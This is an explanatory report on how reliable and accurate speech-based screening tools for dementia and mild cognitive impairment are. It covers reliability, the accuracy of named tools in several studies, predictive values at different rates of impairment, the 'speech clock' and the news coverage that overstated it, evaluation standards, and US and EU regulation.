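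These figures matter most for people near a tool's threshold. Suppose healthy people's risk scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the tool flags anyone above 0.75. If the score has an ICC of 0.75, a quarter of its variance comes from day-to-day variation, which has a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5. Someone whose usual score is 0 will be flagged on about 7% of days. Someone whose usual score is 0.6 will be flagged on 38% of days and will get conflicting results from recordings on two days 47% of the time. About 17% of all healthy people would get different results on two days, or 24% if the ICC were 0.5.

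The published ICCs are for individual features, and a risk score that combines many of them may be steadier. Averaging several recordings also helps. If the day-to-day variation is independent, the ICC of an average of k recordings is:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

An ICC of 0.5 rises to 0.67 with two recordings and 0.75 with three. But repeated testing can change how people speak. Robin and colleagues found that participants tended to say more as the days went on, so a tool developed on first attempts may score a fifth attempt differently.

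In *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, 45 healthy women recorded themselves three times a day for a week. Their voices changed significantly within the day, with poorer voice quality in the morning, but not across the week. If a clinic records patients in the morning and controls in the afternoon, some of the difference between the groups may be due to the time of day.

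## How accurate are these tools in clinical studies, and what would that mean for the people screened?

A reproducible result can still be a poor guide to screening if the study's participants differ from the people a clinic would test. Studies with more participants, milder impairment and recordings from ordinary phones and computers are a better guide. The tools are moderately accurate in these studies, so when few of the people screened are impaired, most of the people they flag will be unimpaired.

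### Earlier studies of mild impairment

Three of the studies listed by Jafari and colleagues tried to detect mild impairment instead of established dementia. One used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US health study. The other two tested products that companies now supply for clinical trials.

| Study | People with MCI | Controls | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
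| Framingham (2023) | 387 | 410 | 0.74 | | |
| Storyteller (2024) | 13 | 44 | 0.70 | 85% | 59% |
| ki:e speech score (2023) | 48 | 356 | 0.73 | 79% | 72% |

The Framingham recordings are of people taking cognitive tests, and the software analysed what they said. A clinic that has given someone those tests already has the scores, so the study is better evidence for automating the tests than for replacing them with a short recording. The people with MCI were also 4.4 years older on average than the controls. If ages had a standard deviation of 8 years in each group, age alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.65.

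Storyteller, made by the London company Novoic, asks people to retell short stories. Its sensitivity of 85% comes from flagging 11 of 13 people, so the true figure could be from about 58% to 96%. The ki:e score, from the German company ki:elements, uses remote recordings of people learning a word list and naming members of a category. Only 12% of the study's participants had MCI, which is closer to the mix in a screening programme than the usual half-and-half sample.

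### Four hundred people on their own devices

*PROCESS-2*, published in May 2026, includes 200 healthy people, 150 with MCI and 50 with dementia. They joined through memory clinics and volunteer registries in the UK. On a web page they opened on a laptop or tablet, they followed a virtual interviewer's instructions to name animals, list words beginning with P and describe the Cookie Theft picture. The researchers held out 80 people for testing.

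The best F1 score for telling impaired from healthy people, averaged over the two groups, was 0.85, from language models given manual transcripts. With automatic transcripts the same models scored between 0.64 and 0.80, and classifiers that used only sound reached 0.70 at most. An accuracy of 85% on 80 people has a 95% interval of about 76% to 91%. The top score was also the best of 70 combinations of task, input and model, all tested on the same people, so it probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Age differences are unlikely to have raised the score, since the controls in the test set were about three and a half years older than the impaired participants.

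Sorting people into three groups was much harder. The best F1 score was 0.59, from manual transcripts of the animal-naming task:

| Diagnosis | Labelled dementia | Labelled MCI | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (10 people) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| MCI (30 people) | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Healthy (40 people) | 2 | 8 | 30 |

If a clinic further examined everyone given either of the first two labels, this model would flag 32 of the 40 impaired people (80%) and clear 30 of the 40 healthy ones (75%). Jafari and colleagues found almost the same pooled averages, 80% and 77%.

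The benchmark also tested how well models could predict MMSE scores. The smallest error was 3.87 points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 3.81, so guessing the average for everyone would have done about as well.

### Storyteller against a questionnaire

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* (Ashish and Turner, November 2026) reports a much larger test of Storyteller, with 7,268 volunteers in the remote part of ADNI4, the current phase of a US Alzheimer's research project. Each volunteer listened to two short stories on a smartphone and retold them immediately, then retold the first one again after a distracting task. Software converted the original story and the retelling into embeddings and scored how close the two were in meaning, from 0 to 100. On the delayed retelling, people with a diagnosis averaged 48 and those without one averaged 63.

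The volunteers also completed a 12-item questionnaire about changes in everyday thinking and answered one question about current memory concerns and another about decline over the past year. Ashish and Turner trained simple models on three-quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the remaining 1,817, of whom 143 (7.9%) had a diagnosis.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Speech alone | 0.751 |
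| Questionnaire alone | 0.792 |
| Questionnaire and demographic details | 0.827 |
| The same, plus speech | 0.853 |
| Questionnaire, demographic details and two memory questions | 0.857 |
| The same, plus speech | 0.875 |

Adding speech measures improved the model, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 without the two memory questions and p < 0.001 with them). But the gain was small, and the two yes-or-no memory questions improved the model about as much as the five speech measures did.

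The comparison probably favours the questions over the speech test, because the diagnoses were self-reported. Volunteers counted as impaired if they said a health professional had told them they had MCI, a memory problem, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. People who have been told this will naturally report concerns about memory, and 97% of them did, compared with 51% of the others. Some volunteers probably had an impairment that no doctor had yet found, and the study would count a correct flag for them as a false alarm.

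Using every input and a threshold fixed before the test, the model flagged 125 of the 143 people with a diagnosis and 425 of the 1,674 without one. Of the people it flagged, 23% had a diagnosis (its positive predictive value, or precision). Of those it did not flag, 98.6% had no diagnosis.

More than a third of the 12,075 people enrolled had no Storyteller recording at the start of the study, while only about 2% lacked a usable questionnaire score. The data do not show why. A test that many people do not complete will miss cases however accurate it is, and those people may differ from the ones who complete it.

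### Patients who went to their doctor

In *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, König, Tröger and colleagues (2026) applied the ki:e score to 736 people in five European studies. The largest group was 415 Swedish patients who had consulted a primary care doctor about cognitive symptoms. Dementia specialists then judged that 132 had no measurable impairment, 169 had MCI and 114 had dementia. The score separated the impaired patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.82. In two German studies, which included 48 people with MCI and 111 without impairment, the AUC was 0.70.

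Three features of the Swedish study probably raised its result. First, the impaired patients were about five years older than the others, and from the published averages, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.69. The difference in scores remained significant after adjustment for age, education and sex, so age explains only part of it. Second, 114 of the patients had dementia, which is easier to detect than MCI. Third, the speech test used a ten-word list from the same battery of cognitive tests that the specialists relied on to diagnose MCI, which makes the test more likely to agree with the diagnosis.

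The study also excluded patients whose symptoms clearly had another cause, such as depression or psychosis. Doctors have to assess these patients too, and depression can make a person's speech resemble that of someone with cognitive impairment.

Still, this is the most realistic setting in which a company's speech score has been compared with specialist diagnosis in several hundred patients. The patients, or their relatives or doctors, were already worried about their cognition. Neither this study nor the ADNI4 study tested people who visit a surgery for unrelated reasons, as a general screening programme would.

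### What 1,000 people would be told

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool treats people whose condition is already known. A person with a test result needs to know the reverse, the chance that the result is right, and that depends on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a tool with the pooled sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 77% is used to screen 1,000 older people, of whom 100 are impaired, it flags 80 of the impaired people and 207 (23%) of the 900 healthy people. Of the 287 people flagged, 28% are impaired. In a study sample of 500 impaired and 500 healthy people, the same tool correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 115, so 78% of those flagged are impaired.

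The table adds two settings. One uses the 68% impairment rate of the Swedish patients, and the other combines the 2024 Storyteller figures with the 7.9% rate of diagnosis in ADNI4.

| Setting, per 1,000 people | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Flagged people who are impaired | Impaired people missed | Cleared people who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half study sample | 400 | 115 | 78% | 100 | 21% |
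| Patients with symptoms, 68% impaired | 544 | 74 | 88% | 136 | 36% |
| General screening, 10% impaired | 80 | 207 | 28% | 20 | 3% |
| Storyteller, 7.9% impaired | 67 | 378 | 15% | 12 | 2% |

The 2023 ki:e study shows the same effect with real participants. The tool's sensitivity and specificity imply that it flagged about 38 people with MCI and 100 without it, so only about 28% of the people flagged had MCI (the positive predictive value).

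Most flags in general screening are therefore false alarms. Of the people the tool clears, 97% are healthy, but 90% of everyone screened was already healthy, so a clear result adds only a little reassurance. Among patients with symptoms, a flag is usually right, but more than a third of the people the tool clears are impaired, so a doctor could not safely send them home on the basis of that result.

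These calculations keep sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both may be lower among people with milder impairment or minor complaints, so the tools may perform worse than calculated.

### The price of each mistake

A false alarm can leave a healthy person worried for weeks or months, lead to further tests, and change how relatives treat them. It also uses up an appointment that someone else needed. At 10% prevalence, the tool produces about 2.6 false alarms for every case it finds. With Storyteller's earlier figures, the ratio is 5.6. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a person gains from learning of the impairment early, which accuracy studies do not measure.

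False reassurance is less common than false alarms in general screening but can do more harm to the individual. Someone who has noticed a change may stop looking for an explanation. The new antibody drugs against amyloid work best in MCI and mild dementia, according to König and colleagues, so a delay can reduce the benefit. Some causes of poor thinking, such as anaemia, infection and severe lack of sleep, can be treated at once if a doctor finds them.

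Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a tool has to separate the groups better, for example by combining speech with other information, as the ADNI4 models did.

### Paper tests and blood tests

Speech tools can be compared fairly with an existing test only on the same patients. The animal-naming count from 2004 did far better than any speech tool above, but it was tested on telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and would do worse on MCI.

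Caro, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures*, compared speech with other measures in the same people. They recorded 33 Latino patients with Alzheimer's disease and 33 healthy controls doing verbal fluency tasks, tested their memory, planning and attention, and scanned their brains. Classifiers using speech matched or outperformed those using the other measures. With 66 people, however, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so classifiers that appeared to match could differ considerably in accuracy. The participants were also either diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or healthy, so the result does not show how the methods compare in people with unclear symptoms.

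Speech scores and paper tests agree only partly. The ki:e score had a correlation with the MMSE of 0.49 in the Swedish patients and 0.44 in the German studies, where its correlation with a more sensitive combination of memory and thinking tests was 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 means that two tests share about a quarter of their variation. Among Spanish participants who had memory complaints but normal test results, the correlation with the MMSE was only 0.15, probably because nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. *Associations between remote speech‐based and paper‐and‐pencil cognitive assessments* covers 91 people from the same Spanish cohort and reports moderate correlations with more detailed paper tests. We can't tell from low agreement which test is wrong, but it means a clinic cannot simply replace one with the other.

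The most established blood test measures p-tau217, an altered form of tau. Like other biomarkers, p-tau217 indicates the disease process rather than symptoms, so the test cannot replace an assessment of thinking. A speech test cannot show the cause of an impairment.

Some researchers have tried to predict the disease process from speech anyway. König and colleagues compared the ki:e score with proteins in the spinal fluid of people who had cognitive complaints or MCI. For amyloid, the AUC was 0.74 in the Swedish patients, 0.69 in the Spanish patients and close to chance, at 0.56, in the Scottish patients. For tau, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. None of these studies tested speech and blood tests against the same diagnosis in the same patients, which a clinic would need before choosing between them.

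### Uses that can tolerate errors

The most obvious use is triage, in which a speech test decides who takes a more expensive test next. Suppose the 287 people flagged in the general screening example take a second test with the same accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The second test flags 64 of the 80 impaired people and 48 of the 207 healthy ones. Of the people flagged by both tests, 57% are impaired, but the two tests together have missed 36 of the 100 cases. The gain is smaller if the errors are related. A healthy person who speaks slowly may fail two speech tests for the same reason, so the second test should be of another kind.

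Recruitment for drug trials suits the tools better. To find 100 people with MCI in a population where 10% have it, a trial would have to examine 1,000 people. With speech screening, it would record 1,250 people over the phone or internet, examine the 359 whom the tool flags, and find the same 100. Missing the other 25 is acceptable for the trial, provided they do not differ much from those it finds. Nobody is told they are impaired until they have been examined.

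Monitoring one person over time reduces the effect of differences between people, since each speaker is compared with their own earlier results. In *Follow‐up remote cognitive testing improves detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Fristed, Weston and colleagues (2025) studied 76 unimpaired people and 21 with MCI who took Storyteller twice, six months apart. They found that the second test improved detection of MCI, but with 21 cases the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

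Day-to-day variation is the main obstacle to monitoring. If a score has an ICC of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1 among healthy people, the difference between two recordings of an unchanged person has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. About one in twenty unchanged people will have scores that rise or fall by more than 1.4. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to an average gap of only 0.95 between impaired and healthy people, so a person could decline from typical health to typical MCI without two single recordings showing it clearly.

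### The speech clock

In the most widely reported study of 2026 in this field, *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a person's age from their speech, not to make a diagnosis. They recorded 2,928 Spanish speakers in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, including 1,504 healthy people, 1,068 with Alzheimer's disease, 332 with forms of frontotemporal dementia and 24 with MCI. They then subtracted each person's actual age from the estimate. The difference is the "speech age gap", which is positive when someone sounds older than they are.

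The gap was larger in every patient group than in healthy people. The healthy participants were ten years younger on average than the Alzheimer's patients, but the researchers removed the effect of age from the gap, and the differences remained in a sample matched for age, sex and education. Hernandez and colleagues report the size of the differences as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random patient has a larger gap than a random control, minus the chance of the reverse. It converts directly into an AUC:

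AUC = (1 + delta) / 2

The deltas of 0.33 to 0.76 correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 to 0.88. The gap was largest in the 77 people with frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects language, whose problem a listener would also notice. For the other patients, the separation was no better than with the tools above.

The clock is also imprecise for individuals. Its estimates correlated 0.67 with real age, but they were off by 9 years on average, with a root mean square error of 11.05 years. Guessing the average age for every healthy participant would have given nearly the same root mean square error, because their ages had a standard deviation of 11.2 years. Either the clock improves very little on that guess, or the researchers measured its error on people whose ages varied more widely.

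News reports often went further than the study:

- Europa Press' *¿Puede tu voz indicar cómo envejeces y tu salud cognitiva?* (2026) had a headline saying that speech clocks show a person's age and dementia risk. The study recorded people once and did not follow them, so it cannot show who will develop dementia.
- 24 Horas' *La voz revela cómo envejece el cerebro* (2026) described a clock able to detect cognitive impairment. The study found average differences between groups, and with 24 cases of MCI it has little to offer on early detection.
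- Euronews' *The way you speak could reveal early signs of brain ageing* (2026) was more cautious, but nearly all of the patients already had dementia.

Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* also linked the clock to dementia risk, but added that the method needs testing over time and in other languages. Dolan (2026), in *Just a few minutes of speech may offer a window*, stayed closer to the evidence, reporting that speech age tends to be older in people with dementia. The "few minutes" also need qualification, because neuropsychologists gave participants seven speaking tasks in quiet rooms, including four fluency tests and a story that people retold immediately and again 20 to 30 minutes later.

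Several reports also mentioned links with biological measures. The correlation between the speech age gap and p-tau217 in blood was 0.21, so the two share about 4% of their variation. The link was not significant among healthy people. Hernandez and colleagues call the clock a "biomarker candidate for research", but they also suggest that it could support early detection.

### Claims about other studies and products

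Coverage of smaller studies has the same weakness. Mishra (2026), in *Researchers Link Frequent Speech Pauses to Possible Early Dementia Warning Signs*, reported on Canadian research into pauses, fillers and word-finding. The research focused on executive function, the mental abilities used for planning and controlling attention. These abilities also vary among healthy people, so a link with pauses is not evidence that pauses predict dementia.

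Researchers sometimes overstate their own results. The Global Brain Health Institute article *Can a One-Minute Speech Test Rival Traditional Tools for Detecting Alzheimer’s?*, written by the team behind a 66-person comparison, describes speech measures as "not a second-rate fallback to standard tools". That may prove true, but the study is too small to establish it and did not test the method in the clinics and communities where the article recommends using it.

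The companies' claims are narrower and easier to check. Novoic's staff state in Skirrow, Meepegama and colleagues (2025), *Storyteller*, that the test has shown an ability to predict MCI and mild Alzheimer's disease, and that trial sponsors are adopting it for pre-screening. The ADNI4 results support a modest version of the first claim. Speech alone ranked a person with a diagnosis above a person without one about 75% of the time, and a model that combined speech with a questionnaire did better than the questionnaire alone.

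The ki:e paper, some of whose authors work for ki:elements, cites an AUC of about 0.81 from earlier work and describes the score's sensitivity to early impairment as robust. Its own AUCs range from 0.70 to 0.82, and the highest comes from the study in which the score and the diagnosis relied on the same word list. The paper says that trials already use the score for pre-screening and that it is not meant to replace full cognitive testing. The formula that combines the score's 70 speech features is proprietary, so other researchers can test the score on new patients but cannot rebuild it.

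## What do evaluation standards and regulators require?

The word "validated", which companies often use to describe speech tests, has no fixed meaning. According to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*, drug companies may use it to mean compliance with quality rules, while others use it to mean that a sensor measures accurately. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A model's performance is known only for the particular people and place in which it was tested.

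Several published standards, none of them laws, make such claims easier to check. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose, appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its result, and the V3 framework describes which parts of a product to test.

### From the microphone to the diagnosis

Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divided the testing of digital measuring devices into three steps. For a speech tool, they work as follows:

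1. Verification checks the raw recording. Developers might play the same speech to each supported phone and compare the results with those from a reference microphone, in the kind of room where patients will use the tool.
2. Analytical validation checks the measurement. If the software reports pause length, developers compare it with pauses that trained listeners have marked by hand, and repeat the recording on another day.
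3. Clinical validation checks the meaning. Developers test whether longer pauses go with a diagnosis or an accepted test score in the people the tool is for.

Verification would have revealed that most patients' recordings in the Chilean dataset had a lower sampling rate than the controls'. Analytical validation would have revealed that the speech recogniser in Nuremberg produced repeated text when healthy people spoke fluently. Berisha and colleagues say that speech researchers tend to skip both steps and go straight to diagnosis.

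Ng and colleagues describe a measure of the semantic relevance of what a person says, which went through analytical and clinical validation. Automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with manual ones, and repeated recordings had an intraclass correlation of 0.73. Adding the measure to other language features raised the correlation between predicted and actual MMSE scores from 0.38 to 0.65. The paper also describes a measure of incoherent speech in schizophrenia that did well at first but, on another dataset, was more closely related to sentence length and the speakers' social background than to accepted signs of thought disorder.

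### What researchers should report

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or test a model predicting a health condition. Its 27 items, with 52 subitems, apply to both regression and machine learning. Researchers should state where participants came from, how they justified the sample size, divided the data, chose any threshold and handled missing data. They should also report results with confidence intervals, including results for key subgroups, and say whether others can obtain the data, code and model.

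STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies that compare an AI test with a reference diagnosis. It was published in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* lists 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised from older ones. The older STARD items, as one completed STARD checklist shows, include whether researchers set the cut-off in advance and whether the people making the diagnosis knew the test result. A speech study that builds a model and tests it as a diagnostic tool needs both guidelines.

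A fully reported study can still use an unsound method. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. Niemelä and colleagues, for example, reported that they had ranked their features outside the cross-validation folds. Readers can therefore spot the problem, but the cross-validated accuracy is still too high.

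### Judging bias

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging prediction models that replaces the 2019 version of PROBAST. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under participants, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome and analysis. Assessors answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and then rate each group. One "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias.

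Moons and colleagues distinguish poor model development, bias and imprecision, which papers often confuse. Poor development produces a weak model, but a careful test can still measure its performance correctly. Bias is a systematic error in measured performance, and imprecision is the uncertainty that comes from testing few people. Assessors also rate applicability, since a fair test on people with established dementia may reveal little about screening for MCI.

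Reviewers of diagnostic test studies have mostly used QUADAS-2, from 2011. Its four parts cover the choice of patients, the test, the reference diagnosis, and the flow and timing of the study. Rutjes (2025), in *QUADAS-3*, reports that QUADAS-2 has more than 12,000 citations but that some of its questions caused problems. The successor, *Quadas-3* (2026), replaces the part on flow and timing with one on analysis. Reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately, which suits speech papers that report dozens of results. They also begin by describing an ideal trial and compare the real study with it.

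| Standard | Purpose | Example of what it can expose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Testing a product | A pause measure that changes with the microphone | Gives no rules for statistical analysis |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting a prediction model | An undisclosed choice of threshold | Researchers can report a flawed method perfectly |
| STARD-AI | Reporting a diagnostic test | Participants who never received a diagnosis | The same |
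| PROBAST+AI | Judging a prediction model | Feature selection on the test speakers | Depends on what the paper discloses |
| QUADAS-2 and QUADAS-3 | Judging a diagnostic test | Controls who are all healthy volunteers | Depends on what the paper discloses |

### One speech study, question by question

The study by Niemelä and colleagues is a useful test case because it uses a popular benchmark and describes its methods clearly. It reports cross-validated accuracies of 80% to 87% on the 156 ADReSS speakers. The table applies shortened versions of the 18 evaluation questions to those figures, with screening as the intended use. Another assessor might answer some of the questions differently.

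| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | | |
| Suitable data source? | Probably yes | A research programme with clinical diagnoses |
| Suitable design? | No | Known patients and healthy volunteers, not people awaiting assessment |
| Representative participants? | No | Nobody aged 80 or over, and no history of stroke or major psychiatric illness |
| **Predictors** | | |
| Same measurement for everyone? | Probably yes | The same software processed every recording |
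| Same preprocessing for everyone? | Probably yes | The organisers applied noise removal to all recordings |
| Measured without knowledge of the diagnosis? | No information | The interviewers may have known it |
| Available when the tool would be used? | Yes | The tool needs only a recording |
| **Outcome** | | |
| Suitable diagnosis? | Probably yes | Autopsies confirmed Alzheimer's disease in 43 of 50 patients |
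| Same definition for everyone? | Probably yes | One programme assessed patients and controls |
| Diagnosis made without the speech features? | Probably yes | Doctors used history and a mental status examination |
| Recording close in time to the diagnosis? | Probably yes | Both come from the programme's regular visits |
| **Analysis** | | |
| Tested beyond the training data? | Yes | Cross-validation and a held-out test set |
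| Enough participants? | No | 78 patients, with 6,923 candidate features |
| Missing data handled properly? | No information | It is unclear how many recordings were unusable |
| Tested without artificial balancing? | Not applicable | The benchmark already has equal groups |
| Leakage avoided? | No | 108 speakers influenced the ranking and then served as test cases |
| Every development step repeated in each fold? | No | The feature ranking happened once, outside the folds |
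| Suitable performance measures? | Probably no | Accuracy does not show whether predicted risks are right |

The participants and analysis groups would both be rated at high risk of bias, and so would the study's cross-validated result overall. Nested cross-validation would fix the two failures that involve the feature ranking, but no change to the analysis would fix the choice of participants.

The same paper contains a better estimate. The best classifier was right for 75% of the 48 held-out speakers when a fixed rule set the number of features. This estimate avoids the leakage problem but is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 85%. An assessor who gave the whole paper one rating would hide the difference between the two estimates.

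The questions also omit two issues that matter for speech, since none requires a silence-only test or covers the reuse of one public test set by many teams. Moons and colleagues describe their questions as a minimum and let assessors add others. They also allow a low overall rating without external validation if the model comes from a large dataset with sound internal testing. This is risky for speech because internal testing cannot detect a cue that runs through all of a clinic's recordings.

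### Do studies follow the standards?

Most AI prediction studies in medicine do not meet evaluation standards. Moons and colleagues report that reviews consistently rated most of these studies at high risk of bias, usually because of small samples, poor handling of missing data, failure to deal with overfitting and inadequate measures of performance. Collins and colleagues report that papers often omit key details, rarely share data or code, and tend to overstate their results.

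Nobody appears to have published a review that scores speech-based dementia studies against TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI. The nearest evidence is indirect. Most of the speech studies that de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues reviewed did not report whether their data were available, and very few of the Alzheimer's studies that Young and colleagues examined met all of their criteria. Many of these studies predate the current guidelines, although the original TRIPOD dates from 2015.

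The 2026 review by Huang and colleagues covers 83 studies that tried to make models work in new settings, 14 of them on speech and text. Most dealt with technical differences, such as those between scanners or microphones, and fewer with new sites. Changes over time, different populations and the routines of real clinics received little attention. A single reviewer chose the studies, so the counts are approximate. The researchers who ran these studies were trying to improve generalisation, so the rest of the field has probably done less.

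### Advice specific to speech

Ng and colleagues collect guidance on how to record a voice and which features to compute, neither of which general standards explain. For laboratory recordings they favour a head-mounted microphone, which stays at a constant distance from the mouth, and audio without compression, automatic volume adjustment or noise cancellation. Background noise should be at least 15 decibels below the voice. People recording themselves at home cannot meet these conditions, so the software should measure the noise beforehand and prompt the speaker to move if necessary. Developers should also store the microphone type and noise level with each recording, so they can later check whether either affects the result.

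Berisha and colleagues recommend using a small number of features that researchers have validated individually and that clinicians understand. Ng and colleagues explain the statistical reason, which is that using many features leaves "blind spots", combinations of feature values for which the model has no examples. If a developer has 100 speakers and divides each feature into ten ranges, one feature gives ten combinations, which 100 people can easily fill. Three features give 1,000 combinations, of which the speakers cover at most a tenth, and six give a million, so a new patient will often fall in a blind spot. Correlated features make the problem less extreme than this count suggests, but with 6,000 features and 100 speakers, a model's predictions for such patients are still largely guesses.

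For datasets of only tens of people, Berisha and colleagues advise against training a model on diagnoses. Developers could instead build software that detects something narrower, such as talking around a missing word. Listeners can label that from the recording, and healthy speakers can supply some of the data. Ng and colleagues propose starting with simple models and adding complexity as successful tools justify collecting more data.

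Some of Berisha's team worked at Aural Analytics, which sells a speech test that reports named measures such as speaking rate. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent comparisons, though it does not undermine the statistical argument.

### The case for large pretrained models

Supporters of large models can argue that counting features overstates the problem. A network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech or text has already learned much about language, so it only needs a small clinical dataset to learn which differences matter. Hand-picked measures also limit a model to what clinicians have already noticed. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe a study that fine-tuned GPT-4 on transcripts from DementiaBank. The model distinguished people with MCI from those with normal cognition with an AUC of 0.803 on held-out data, but the study had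 only 174 participants, so the test set was small.

Developers can also make their training data more varied. In one study of voice disorders, adding noise, echo and pitch shifts to the training recordings improved results on other collections. If a clinic can supply some of its own recordings, domain adaptation may also improve results there.

Lu and colleagues' study does not settle the dispute. Pretrained text embeddings did better on average than four selected markers on held-out corpora, though this is probably partly because two corpora seem to share recordings. The markers did better in the worst case.

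According to Ng and colleagues, large language models bring further problems. Small changes to a prompt can change their answers, they perform worse in languages other than English, and their explanation for a correct decision may differ from a clinician's. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply to both large language models and other machine-learning models, so the two do not need separate rules, and a test on new patients can show which works better.

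### A sound study from recruitment to report

A good study starts with a precise intended use, because that determines who should take part. Suppose a tool is meant for people aged 65 and over who visit their family doctor for any reason, and people it flags get a full assessment. The researchers should then invite every eligible visitor in turn over a fixed period. This consecutive recruitment prevents staff from choosing clear cases and brings in people with depression, poor hearing or a different first language, whom many speech datasets exclude.

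Before the first recording, the researchers publish a protocol and freeze the entire system, including the noise removal, speech recogniser, model and threshold. They also decide how to count unusable recordings. If 10% of impaired people cannot complete the task and the tool flags 85% of the others, it finds 76.5% of all impaired people, but a paper that leaves out those who could not complete the task would report 85%.

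Specialists assess everyone in the same way, soon after the recording and without seeing the speech tool's result. If they assessed only the people the tool flagged, they would not find the cases it missed.

The number of participants depends on how precisely the researchers want to estimate sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the number of people with the condition is:

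n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of p = 0.85 and a margin of error of d = 0.05, the study needs 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 ≈ 196 impaired people. If 10% of participants are impaired, it needs about 1,960 participants. Overestimating sensitivity makes the study too small. At 80% sensitivity, the average in published studies of MCI, it needs 246 impaired people and about 2,460 participants. If a third of people do not complete the test, as happened with Storyteller in ADNI4, the researchers have to invite 50% more people.

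In a memory clinic, unimpaired patients become the limiting group. If 68% of patients are impaired, a sample of 288 is enough to include 196 impaired people, but it would include only 92 unimpaired people. A specificity of 77% would then have a margin of about 9 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 850 patients.

Fully diagnosing 1,960 people is expensive. The researchers could instead diagnose everyone the tool flags and a random quarter of those it clears, then count each missed case in that quarter four times. If the tool had 80% sensitivity and 77% specificity, this would take about 910 assessments. But the margin of error on sensitivity would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 10, because the number of missed cases would be estimated from roughly ten people.

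The same participants should take a short paper test, to check whether speech analysis adds anything to it. The report should also include a baseline from age, sex and education, and a test that uses only the silent parts of the recordings. Each subgroup result needs its own confidence interval. With 196 impaired people, half of them women, the sensitivity for women has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For a group of 20 impaired people who speak a second language, the margin is about 16 points, so the study could miss a serious failure in that group.

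The final paper reports the counts of correct and incorrect classifications, the AUC, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value with confidence intervals, and a diagram of how many people dropped out at each stage. It also compares predicted risks with the share of people who had the condition. If the researchers change the threshold after seeing these results, they need to test the new one on new participants.

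Testing continues after release. Ng and colleagues cite an analysis of 32 datasets, not all of them medical, in which 91% of AI models got worse over time. A new phone model or an update to the speech recogniser could make a speech tool perform worse, so developers should repeat their checks after each change.

### Regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its approval, clearance and registration are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Approval follows a detailed review of a high-risk device, while clearance usually means that the FDA has accepted a device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Registration and listing only put a company and its products on record. Companies can sell some types of device, called exempt, without first sending their evidence to the FDA for review.

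In 2022, Aural Analytics announced that the FDA had registered Speech Vitals, a product that measures features of speech such as speaking rate and word search time. The company's press release said the registration "ensures a high standard in disease diagnosis". The trade magazine Speech Technology described the registration as approval in its headline, *Aural Analytics Gets FDA Approval*. The US device database, AccessGUDID, lists *Speech Vitals* as a "Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid, Exempt", which is not evidence that the FDA examined its accuracy. US rules also describe this type of device as an aid for assessing a person's current cognitive function, not for diagnosing a disease.

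No speech-based tool appears to have FDA clearance or approval for detecting dementia or MCI, so there is no such decision whose evidence can be examined. The FDA has authorised software that uses other signals. *Darmiyan's dementia test secures FDA approval* (Philpott, 2024) describes BrainSee, which uses brain scans to predict whether a person with memory-related MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. In August 2026, NeurologyLive (2026) reported clearance of a cognitive assessment tool from VoxNeuro, which analyses electrical activity in the brain instead of the voice.

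Other companies voluntarily publish descriptions of their tools. Canary Speech has a model card (a short document about a model and its use) in a public registry. The card specifies at least 40 seconds of conversation in a quiet place. This information is useful to a clinic, but it is the company's account, not a regulator's decision.

### The European Union and screening bodies

In the EU, software intended to diagnose a disease is a medical device. If a tool informs diagnostic decisions, a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they can go on sale, must normally assess it. The company is already required to supply clinical evidence for the intended use.

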